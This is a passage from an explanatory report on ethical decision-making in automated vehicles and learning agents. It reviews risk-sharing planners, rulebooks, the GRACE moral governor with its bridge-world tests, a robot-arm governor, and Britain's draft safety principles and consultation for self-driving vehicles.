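Geisslinger ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, many of them deliberately dangerous, using the weights from the survey. He compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk, a basic planner that ignored risk, and one that used only the Bayes principle. These are the total harms from all the collisions, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user:

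| Harm to | Ethical | Selfish | Basic | Bayes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 | 9.32 |
| All other road users | 5.73 | 6.57 | 16.38 | 5.58 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users (included above) | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 | 1.58 |
| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 | 14.90 |

The ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56 per cent compared with the selfish one. Total harm fell by only 2 per cent, so the planner mostly moved harm instead of preventing it. Harm to its own car rose by 6 per cent. Harm to other vehicles rose by about a third, from 3.16 to 4.23, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable users from the harm to other road users. This may well be fair, since people in vehicles are better protected and bring more danger to the road.

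The Bayes principle alone achieved nearly all of this. Adding equality and maximin reduced harm to vulnerable users by another 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Differences that small may be due to chance, because the simulations produced few accidents. Counting pedestrians' risk at all clearly helps them. Maximin did badly on its own, with a total harm of 27.91, probably because it leaves out how likely a collision is.

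The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, not only the car's.

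### A small risk against a large breach

The rulebooks defined by Censi and colleagues compare outcomes that have already happened, but a planner has to choose beforehand. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes. Her example shows how strict priorities and weighted sums can each go wrong.

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, towards pedestrians on the pavement. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows at all, there is a further 9 in 1,000 chance that somebody takes this as an invitation to cross. The collision rule measures the square of the impact speed. Multiplying that by the probability gives the expected score:

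| Manoeuvre | Expected collision score | Metres out of lane | Speed lost | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep going but move out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently is the most dangerous choice here because it leads people to step into the road. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above lane keeping, and lane keeping above traffic flow and comfort. If the car applies this order strictly to the expected scores, it brakes hard to a stop, as it would for almost any group of people on a pavement.

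Suppose the car cannot brake hard and can remove the risk only by moving 3.5 metres sideways, across a solid line and into an empty oncoming lane. If safety has strict priority over the law, the car does this even for a risk of one in a billion. If the law has strict priority instead, the car stays behind the line even when it is almost certain to hit somebody. The aircraft agent's ranking had the same weakness.

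A weighted sum takes into account how large each score is. If the collision score has a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1, keeping going has a penalty of 2.25. The car moves out 1 metre, which has a penalty of 1, but stays in its lane because moving out 3.5 metres has a penalty of 3.5. These choices seem sensible. Now suppose the car has no room to move out, and the chance that somebody steps out regardless is 1 in 100. The penalty is 22.5 for keeping going and 27.25 for braking hard, because of the delay and discomfort. The car keeps going, with a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a person at 54 km/h. A larger weight would fix this case, but some combination of small benefits could still outweigh a serious danger.

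Wongpiromsarn solves the strict version's problem by setting an acceptable threshold for each risk and counting only the excess. If the threshold for the collision score were 1, the car would keep going at the original score of 0.225. If somebody were ten times as likely to step out, the score would be 2.25 and the car would brake. The maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner works in much the same way, so the thresholds make the two designs more similar.

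They still differ below the threshold, where the rulebook ignores the remaining risk and so would not move the car over slightly within its lane to reduce it. Geisslinger's planner keeps that risk in its cost function and would move the car. An engineer could make the rulebook do the same by adding the remaining risk as the lowest rule, which is one of the three safe changes. Neither Wongpiromsarn nor Geisslinger and colleagues say what the acceptable risk should be, and the car's behaviour depends heavily on that number.

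Geisslinger's planner also has no term for the car's own traffic offences in its cost function, which covers risk, lost time and comfort. In his simulations, a penalty for straying from the route would discourage some of these offences. Otherwise the planner would not penalise a large breach of the law that made the journey slightly safer, so the car would need a separate legal check.

### Inside the planner or outside it

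A planner with ethics built in can make finer adjustments than an outside layer, whose options are often as coarse as braking or driving on. Geisslinger gives the example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist, where moving towards either one shifts some of the risk. A planner with that risk in its cost function can move the car over by 20 centimetres and adjust again at the next time step.

There is also no second module whose output could conflict with the planner's, as there is in the Highway Code and Delft designs. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) takes the integration further by building a rulebook into model predictive control, the method that steers the Delft car.

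An ethical layer outside the planner is easier to inspect than ethics built into it, because a model checker could not search every case for a planner that relies on a neural network and continuous costs. Watching the car would not help much either. Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish planners usually chose such similar trajectories that the difference was hardly noticeable in any one scene and appeared only in totals over many scenes. An inspector would need a large set of simulations or the source code. TUM has published its code, but a manufacturer might not.

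A company can also add a separate layer to a planner it already has, and replace that layer when the law changes. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a system by Han and colleagues that looks up the traffic rules for a scene and removes manoeuvres that would break them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. This would supply the legal check that Geisslinger's planner lacks. But a filter that acts before the planner has calculated any risks can remove a manoeuvre the car needs to avoid harming someone. If it ruled out every move across the centre line, the car could not swerve round somebody who had fallen in the road.

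Neither group compared its planner with a separate layer on the same car, so the choice still depends on these arguments. They support calculating risk inside the planner, where small adjustments matter most, and keeping the firm limits outside it so that somebody can check them.

Rulebooks can serve both purposes, because people can read the order of priorities without knowing how the planner works. Wongpiromsarn's version can rank trajectories from any planner, including one that learned to drive from data. She suggests that a regulator could write the basic rulebook and use it to judge journeys afterwards, while the manufacturer adds its own treatment of risk for planning. The regulator could then examine a car's record without approving every weight in its planner.

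## GRACE: separate moral reasoning for learning agents

The aircraft agent and similar designs compare plans that people have written and labelled. An agent that learns its behaviour may have no such plans. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts a neural network to increase them. The result is a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. An engineer cannot tell from the network why the agent waited for a pedestrian, or whether the pedestrian's safety affected its decision.

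Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call this the flattening problem, because a single function mixes what is useful with what is right. They propose GRACE, the Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, which keeps moral reasoning in a separate program with explicit rules and leaves the learned agent to work out how to do its job. They intend it for almost any kind of agent, from robots to large language models.

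### Three modules and an adviser

Each time the agent has to act, GRACE goes through three steps:

1. The moral module picks out the morally relevant facts and derives which types of action are permitted.
2. The decision module, which contains the learned agent, proposes the most useful specific action of a permitted type.
3. The guard checks that the proposed action really is of a permitted type. If it isn't, the guard blocks it and can ask for another proposal or suggest one.

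GRACE separates types of action, such as protecting private data, from specific actions, such as dialling a particular number, because moral reasons usually concern types. The same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder, and only some of those descriptions matter morally.

The moral module stores its reasons as rules of the form "if this fact holds, take this type of action", and ranks some of them above others. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. A higher-ranked rule overrides a lower-ranked one when both apply and require incompatible actions, but the lower-ranked rule stays in the store for later cases. If two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the agent may follow either.

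A moral adviser outside the system watches what the agent does. The adviser could be a committee of experts or another program, though DFKI, the German research centre behind GRACE, expects it will usually be a human. An adviser who objects to an action has to state what type of action the agent should have taken and why.

### A therapy assistant and a threat of self-harm

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant, though they stress that they don't endorse using AI in therapy. The assistant starts with two rules: protect private data, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule takes priority.

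A depressed patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private, so the privacy rule applies and permits only actions that protect it. The assistant cannot usefully alert anyone without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The guard approves because this does not disclose any private information.

The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable. The moral module first locates the fault. Reporting was not among the permitted types of action, so the fault is in the stored reasons, not in the decision module or the guard. The moral module then adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case, here only the privacy rule.

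Later the patient sends a similar message and asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules now apply:

| Situation | Rules that apply | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| First message, before the correction | Privacy | Protect the location |
| First message, after the correction | Privacy, reporting | Report the danger |
| Message with a request not to intervene | Privacy, wishes, reporting | Report the danger or follow the wish |

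Reporting overrides privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes, so the decision module chooses. In the example it decides to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. The guard would also have allowed the assistant to stay silent. Jahn and colleagues see an advantage in leaving this choice to the module, because a learned agent can estimate how serious the danger is and whether intervening would work. But the hardest moral choice in the example is then made by the part of the system whose reasoning nobody can read.

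The logic also has a gap. Once the reporting rule has overridden the privacy rule, the privacy rule stays overridden even if the assistant decides to follow the patient's wish instead. The assistant would then not report to the emergency services, but no rule on its list would stop it from telling anyone else the location.

A single correction applies to every later case with the same facts, which saves the adviser a lot of work, but it can also apply to cases where it shouldn't. The new rule mentions foreseeable harm but not how severe it is, so the assistant might report a patient who plans to get drunk. The adviser could fix this by adding a higher-ranked rule for minor harms, but only after the assistant had made the mistake.

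### A delivery agent on a bridge

Jahn and colleagues name two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but their paper contains no test results or proofs. They have not yet chosen a formal language for describing types of action. They plan to measure how much the layer reduces performance, how reliably it works, and whether real people can advise it.

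There are results for a forerunner of GRACE. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues worked out its logic in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). For her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), Dargasz built and tested an agent that uses this logic. The agent delivers a package across a river in a small grid world. People cross the same narrow bridge, and the agent may push them in if it bumps into them. Other people fall in on their own and drown unless the agent pulls them out.

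Separate neural networks learned to deliver, to rescue people, and to recognise moves that would push somebody off the bridge. A program played the adviser. It taught the agent two rules, to rescue people in the water and not to push anyone in, and ranked rescue first. Dargasz compared this agent with one that had learned everything from a single combined reward:

| In 1,000 runs | Agent with reasons | Agent with combined reward |
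|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

All 44 pushes happened when someone was drowning and another person stood in the way, so the agent was doing what its adviser had taught it. The other agent did better by waiting one step for the bridge to clear, and it still reached the drowning person in time. It had also learned where a person would fall in, and waited there beforehand.

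Dargasz replies that this agent had merely memorised one small world. When she moved the dangerous spot, it rescued people in only 61 of the 791 runs where somebody fell in. But the agent with reasons also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such runs, because its rescue network had also learned the old spot. Its advantage was that she had to retrain only that network to repair it.

The agent also doesn't consider probability in its moral reasoning. Dargasz started 1,000 runs with one person in the water and another in the way, and gave the person in the water a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The agent completed the rescue in 413 runs and pushed somebody off the bridge in 450. She defends the fixed order of priorities, arguing that an agent guided by expected rewards might suddenly change them when the chance of drowning rose from 10 to 11 per cent, a difference that hardly matters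 morally. But she accepts that a large enough change should matter, and that her design has no straightforward way to include it.

### A guard that forbids too much

Dargasz's tests also show that adding a guard to an already trained agent can stop it from doing its task. One world had two bridges, and a person stood permanently on the shorter route. An agent trained without the guard learned to go that way. When she switched the guard on, the agent no longer pushed anyone, but it also failed to deliver a single package in 1,000 runs because it kept trying to step onto the blocked bridge. After she retrained it with the guard on, it took the other bridge and delivered every package.

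She then moved the person to the other bridge. The guard, also a trained network, did not detect the new danger, and the agent pushed people in 438 times. Retraining only the guard stopped the pushing but cut deliveries to 586. The agent worked properly again only after she retrained both.

These results are evidence against adding a guard to a finished agent without changing the agent itself. Jahn and colleagues say GRACE works without changes to the agent inside it, but they also describe the decision module as a version of that agent adapted to take the permitted actions into account. The bridge tests support adapting it. GRACE can also give the agent the moral module's reasons, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error why its proposals keep failing. This might avoid some retraining for a language model, which can read an explanation, but nobody has tested it.

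### Who supplies the labels and the advice

The moral module can apply a rule only if it detects the facts that trigger it. It could miss the danger in a patient's message such as "you won't have to worry about me after tonight", which mentions neither harm nor a place. Baum and colleagues assume that the agent already has the morally relevant facts and can tell which steps count as, say, a rescue. In the bridge world, the simulation supplied the facts. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching a specific action to a type is difficult when the action's results are uncertain, and that the guard's check may then be "probabilistic at best".

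Even with the right facts, the modules can interpret a rule differently. In Dargasz's work, the adviser interpreted "do not push anyone" as a rule to stay off an occupied bridge. The network had learned only to avoid actual pushes, so the agent still walked onto the bridge. The adviser's objections had no effect because the agent's stored reasons were already correct. GRACE is supposed to forward such objections to the module at fault, but Jahn and colleagues do not work out how that module would learn from them.

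Advisers can also contradict one another. Suppose one ranks rescuing above waiting and another, after a different case, ranks them the other way round. Baum and colleagues' published update rule adds the second priority without removing the first. Each rule then overrides the other, and on the natural reading of Horty's definitions neither remains binding, so the agent would be free to continue its delivery. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent advice to future research and planned to use an automatic adviser to avoid it.

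A consistent adviser may still be wrong, or may speak for only some of the people affected. Dargasz does not want just anybody to have this authority, and she is also wary of public opinion, because popular approval does not make a reason good. She suggests choosing advisers through voting and public deliberation, involving ethicists, and starting the agent with reasons that many ethical theories support. She offers these as directions, not a complete solution. Jahn and colleagues add that GRACE can be useful even if people don't agree on moral truth, because they can read and challenge its reasons.

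That is a fair defence of the design, but it makes the agent's trustworthiness depend on the adviser's. Dargasz says her agent is morally trustworthy if the adviser's reasoning is sound, because the agent reasons competently and reliably acts on its conclusions. No human advised the agent or judged whether its displayed reasons made it easier to trust.

### A governor for robot arms

One way to get labels is to learn them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, did this for robot arms. "Neuro-symbolic" means combining a neural network with explicit rules. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Their governor gives it a written description of the arm's next task and calculates a risk score:

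risk = 0.6 × probability of being unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and variance measures how far apart the two labels' probabilities are. The arm carries out the task if the risk is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position.

The symbolic part is essentially just this threshold, so the governor has no stored reasons that an adviser could correct. With only two labels, all three terms of the formula depend on the probability that the task is unsafe, and their total always rises with it, so a threshold on that probability alone would produce the same decisions.

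The test results are poor for a safety device:

| | Governor's model: acceptable | Governor's model: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable descriptions | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable descriptions | 419 | 866 |

It was right about 73 per cent of the time. It missed about a third of the unacceptable descriptions and objected to more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. Its errors on the training examples almost disappeared while its loss on new ones roughly tripled, a sign that it had memorised the training examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but consider it consistent with a cautious filter. But a cautious filter would produce more false alarms than misses, and this one produced more misses. A larger, newer model would probably do better.

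They call the governor "real-time" and say its delays are low, but report no response times. They tested it on written descriptions of simulated tasks, not on a physical arm. Since it reads only the description, it would give "pass the knife" the same score whether or not a child had just reached across the table. They intend it to work alongside ordinary safety sensors, which would have to detect the child, and plan to add cameras and distance sensors later. Moving to a safe position can also be dangerous, for instance when the arm is holding a patient upright.

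### Adding up deviations over time

GRACE's guard and the robot-arm governor both decide whether to allow the next action. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) argues that small deviations can add up to unacceptable behaviour even if each looks tolerable, especially where several agents interact. It criticises earlier governors, including GRACE, for judging individual actions or short plans. This criticism is a little unfair to GRACE, whose action types can cover long sequences, such as a whole rescue.

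In their design, each norm has a formula that gives zero or more when the agent complies and a negative number when it doesn't. The deviation at any moment is the weighted sum of the violations. A filter then replaces the agent's proposed action with the one that minimises:

(change to the action)² + strength × deviation

If a robot is about to move at 2 metres per second where the norm allows 1, a filter with a strength of 1 slows it to 1.5. The total penalty is then 0.75, made up of 0.25 for the change and 0.5 for the remaining violation, whereas slowing it to 1 would give a penalty of 1. The filter therefore allows a partial violation, which suits a norm about comfort better than one against hitting people. The robot complies fully only if the strength is 2 or more.

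Batzorig and colleagues also keep a running total, which they call mechanical guilt:

guilt = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

D is the deviation at each step, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The total is mainly a record for human overseers. The basic filter doesn't use it, but a more elaborate version would plan ahead to keep future deviations low. An overseer should set γ to 1. At 0.9, a violation at step 50 counts for about half a per cent of the same violation at the start, which would hide the gradual drift the total is meant to reveal.

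They hope that guilt will approach zero as people and machines work together for longer, and treat this as the mark of a dependable relationship. But guilt is a sum of violations, so it can never go down, and it stays at zero only if the agent never violates anything. An average per step would be a better measure.

They tested the filter on four simulated agents crossing a shared space to reach their own goals, with 200 runs for each version:

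| Norms in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own behaviour | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also the distance between agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from adding a norm about the distance between agents, not from summing deviations. Without that norm, the total would not have reflected the problem. Similarly, when robotaxis all stop at once in a power cut, a filter could count the blocked street as a violation only if it had a norm for the whole group.

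Batzorig and colleagues prove that the deviation is zero exactly when the agent meets every norm, that a best correction exists under mild conditions, and that raising the strength never increases the expected guilt that an optimally planning agent accumulates. For these proofs, they assume that somebody has already written the right norms, which they acknowledge is difficult when people disagree or standards change. They have not yet compared the filter with existing safety methods or worked out how separate agents would share responsibility for a group norm.

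The third proof does not show how far to increase the strength. In the single-agent simulations, values between 0.8 and 2 gave a reasonable balance, and higher values made the agent too cautious to do its task well. Those numbers depend on how the designer scores the task and the violations, so they would not carry over to a delivery robot or a car.

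## Britain's draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles

In most of the prototypes, researchers chose the principles themselves. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles and to take it into account when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The government published a draft of ten principles in June 2026. Half of them call for judgement as well as obedience to traffic rules, but none specifies when a car may break a rule.

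### The careful and competent driver

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The minister must frame the principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

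The phrase "careful and competent" comes from criminal law, where driving below that standard is careless. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, which Reed and colleagues quote, driving is dangerous if it falls far below the standard and a competent and careful driver would find the danger obvious. The standard is therefore the legal minimum for every driver. It may still be higher than the average standard of driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

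The two Law Commissions had asked the public whether self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, and the Commissions left the decision to the minister.

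The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes the careful and competent level, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same level, and that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The paper also cites a study by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

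The department also rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain's trials are too small to produce statistically significant figures, and collision data from vehicles already in use comes too late to inform the decision to authorise them. These are good reasons not to require a collision rate before authorisation, but weaker reasons not to set a target for later years, when larger fleets will have produced more data.

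### Ten principles and no order of priority

| Principle | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Obedience to rules |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | Driving skill |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | Judgement |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Judgement |
| 5. Behave predictably | Judgement |
| 6. Improve road safety for everyone | Judgement |
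| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision | Judgement |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Mostly obedience to rules |
| 9. Drive autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits | Sound engineering |
| 10. Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate | Sound engineering and evidence |

The sorting is approximate, because the Highway Code already advises drivers to adapt to the weather and to be considerate. Principle 1 includes the whole Code, which gives the Code's advice more force for self-driving cars than for human drivers. A human driver commits no offence merely by ignoring a "should", but an assessor could count the same lapse against a self-driving car.

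Under Principle 3, vehicles should take "contextually appropriate action" to avoid or minimise harm, which would cover how slowly a car should pass a school at drop-off time. Principle 10 requires any comparison with human drivers to use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The department cites Waymo's finding of 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but a comparison with ordinary American drivers would not satisfy this principle.

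Principle 6 comes closest to an ethical principle for sharing risk. A vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The department says elsewhere in the paper that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The draft wording is weaker, because it seems to allow a small increase in danger to cyclists if the department considers it proportionate. The principle also has no weights for comparing a passenger's risk with a pedestrian's, which a planner like the one from Munich would need.

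The draft also does not rank the principles. Suppose a fire engine comes up behind a self-driving car in a narrow street, and the car could let it through by mounting an empty pavement. Principle 8 gives some support for doing so. But principle 1 includes the Highway Code, under which drivers should avoid mounting the kerb for emergency vehicles. An engineer could not tell from the draft which principle an assessor would put first.

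### Before authorisation and every year after it

A self-driving vehicle would face two checks before going into service. In type approval, officials examine its technical safety, and under the draft UN regulation they would also examine the manufacturer's tests and safety management. In authorisation, the minister decides whether the vehicle passes the self-driving test and must have "particular regard" to the principles. Because the principles guide the minister's decision, they are more like a driving examiner's criteria than the rules in an agent's program.

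The department wants to assess how automated vehicles behave. The government agencies for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the driving examiner's assessment for this purpose. They will use it first for commercial pilot schemes, and the department expects it to help with authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, but its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This standard is much higher than the legal minimum, although both have the same name.

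The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. But a test covers one version of the software in a limited number of situations. A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault when the cars were already carrying passengers.

Monitoring after authorisation therefore matters as much as the first test. The minister must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles have performed, including how consistent this was with the principles. The department has not decided what to measure. Many respondents to its call for evidence wanted it to count near misses and breaches of traffic rules, but several from industry called near misses an impractical and unhelpful measure. Counting only collisions would have missed the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall.

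The company responsible for keeping an authorised vehicle up to standard must also ensure it complies with the principles. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, a vehicle that never needs a driver will also have an operator, who deals with matters such as roadworthiness and breakdowns. The draft does not cover handover, which the department plans to address in other regulations.

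### No principle on explainability

The government had suggested leaving out three possible principles: explainability, resistance to cyberattacks, and the ability to drive without human monitoring. Its analysis of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), reports that 61 per cent of those who answered the question on this agreed with leaving them out and 26 per cent disagreed. The question covered all three principles together, so these figures do not show how many people would have included explainability.

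Those who wanted explainability included argued that the public needs to understand why a vehicle acted as it did in order to trust it. They also thought that leaving explainability out could weaken ethical oversight and make unfair treatment harder to detect. The department replied that explainability and cyber resilience are "best dealt with elsewhere". It names the document that sets out its approach to cyber security, but does not name one for explainability.

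Judging a car by its driving has advantages, since pedestrians are better off with a safe car that cannot explain itself than with a dangerous one that can. But two cars can behave identically in a test for different reasons and then behave differently in a situation the test did not include. An inspector could look for those reasons in the plans and logs of a BDI agent. The draft would give a manufacturer no explicit credit for building an agent whose reasons an inspector can read, and it does not require an ethical layer.

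### What organisations told the government

The call for evidence ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025 and drew 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine from the insurance sector and seven vehicle or technology developers. The department counted none from universities or disability groups. Many respondents skipped questions, and the percentages below exclude respondents who were neutral or didn't know.

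| Question | Answers | Yes or agree | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the proposed use before deployment right? | 53 | 45% | 23% |
| Is the proposed use after deployment right? | 60 | 57% | 13% |
| Should there be a principle on equality and fairness? | 59 | 85% | 10% |
| Should that principle cover all road users? | 55 | 80% | 2% |
| Are any other principles needed? | 55 | 45% | 22% |

Support for fairness led to principle 6. Respondents worried that sensors might overlook children because of their height, or fail to recognise wheelchair users. Some pointed out that facial recognition systems have failed with non-white faces and feared that cars could have the same problem. Opponents said that the UN regulation already covered fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

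Some respondents considered the safety standard of careful and competent driving too low for a machine that never gets tired, while others considered it realistic. Some critics objected that the government would rely too heavily on safety evidence from manufacturers, and contrasted this with how it regulates medicines. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a safety charity, was more favourable. Its *Response to Department for Transport* agrees with the government's account of how the principles might inform safety requirements before deployment.

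Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, announced the consultation on the draft on 17 June 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), he said the government would seek the views of road users' organisations, safety groups and self-driving businesses, as the Act requires. Intelligent Transport Systems UK (ITS UK), an industry association, called the draft "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

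The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) discusses criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in the city. These include road danger, congestion, accessibility and the safeguarding of passengers. They go beyond the draft principles, which leave passengers' wellbeing to other regulations.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced a decision since. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. The government expects the rest of the regulations to be in place in the second half of 2027.

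### Six workshops with the public

The department also commissioned DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research to find out what the public thought of the careful and competent standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in all. The researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers in Leicester, in the smaller city of Stirling, and in the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Participants questioned an expert, discussed casualty statistics, worked through driving scenarios and sorted kinds of safety evidence. They completed surveys before and after.

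| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for judging automated vehicles? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, but the sample was small and unrepresentative and there was no comparison group, so the result does not show that most of the country would agree. The researchers think that a graph presenting careful and competent driving as a "golden standard", well above the average, may have raised support. They report that people accepted the benchmark only once it was clear that it exceeded average driving.

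The researchers recommend defining careful and competent driving as the standard of the very best drivers, but in criminal law the term means the level below which driving becomes careless. Some of the support may therefore have been for a stricter standard than the one the minister would apply. If a self-driving car makes a mistake that an ordinary lawful driver might make, people who expected the stricter standard could feel misled.

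Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and giving others room, and seldom in terms of casualty figures. Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" to the benchmark, and others wanted "common sense" or intuition, which are much harder to test. When the researchers described a road incident, participants rarely accepted an excuse and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

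Participants disagreed about how strictly self-driving cars should obey the rules of the road. Non-drivers in Norfolk wanted cars to follow the Highway Code very closely, though their list of requirements also allowed a car to break the law to avoid an accident. Drivers there wanted cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and some feared that rigid rule-following would frustrate other drivers and lead them to take risks.

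The survey after the workshops also asked which kind of information people would trust most as evidence that a vehicle was safe. Of the 84 people who answered, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 6 chose clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk. This suggests that an ethical layer would earn more trust if an independent body tested it than if its manufacturer explained it, although people could choose only one answer and the others may still have valued explanations. Participants distrusted manufacturers' own claims and did not want companies "marking their own homework".

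### The case for a stated ethical goal

Nick Reed, who founded Reed Mobility and helped write the workshop report, had already argued in 2021 that strict compliance with traffic rules may not make roads as safe as possible. He and his colleagues studied answers to the Law Commissions' consultation on self-driving cars, which drew 178 responses.

One question was whether the cars should ever exceed the speed limit. Supporters gave examples such as speeding up to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives, and some suggested allowing it for at most 5 or 10 seconds. Opponents feared that any tolerance would become the new speed limit. They also argued that a car that has to speed to complete a manoeuvre should not have started it. The second objection is strong, because a self-driving car can leave a large margin when it plans to overtake. But it doesn't cover every case, because an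 oncoming vehicle may pull out of a side road after the car has begun to overtake.

A majority thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the pavement as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority opposed it in all circumstances because of the danger to people on the pavement, particularly those who might not see or hear the car coming.

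Because of this disagreement, Reed and colleagues argue that governments should publish ethical goal functions, the formulas a car would use to score its options. Otherwise, manufacturers will have to choose the formulas themselves, and different brands may treat pedestrians differently.

A made-up example shows why a government would have to decide how much weight to give a bystander's risk. Suppose a car that stays on the road has a 10 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it mounts the pavement, it has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian with a harm of 0.8. The expected harm is 0.05 on the road and 0.008 on the pavement, so a car that minimises harm and counts everyone equally mounts the pavement. But the pedestrian had no part in creating the danger. If her risk is multiplied by ten, the pavement scores 0.08 and the car stays on the road.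 If it is multiplied by five, the pavement scores 0.04 and the car still mounts it.

Reed and colleagues do not propose such weights. They want an international body to agree on the framework, and each country to set its own values after public consultation and simulation. The government would revise the values as evidence came in. Besides outcomes, the function could take account of who acts, how they act and how the event unfolds. Reed and colleagues reject letting each owner choose how selfish the car should be, because a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.

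They also think it would be difficult to use the function only in emergencies, because somebody would have to define an emergency in advance. But if the function runs throughout the journey, it could break a rule for a small safety gain on almost any street. To prevent this, it would need a threshold or a heavy penalty for being unpredictable.

### The duty of care as an alternative

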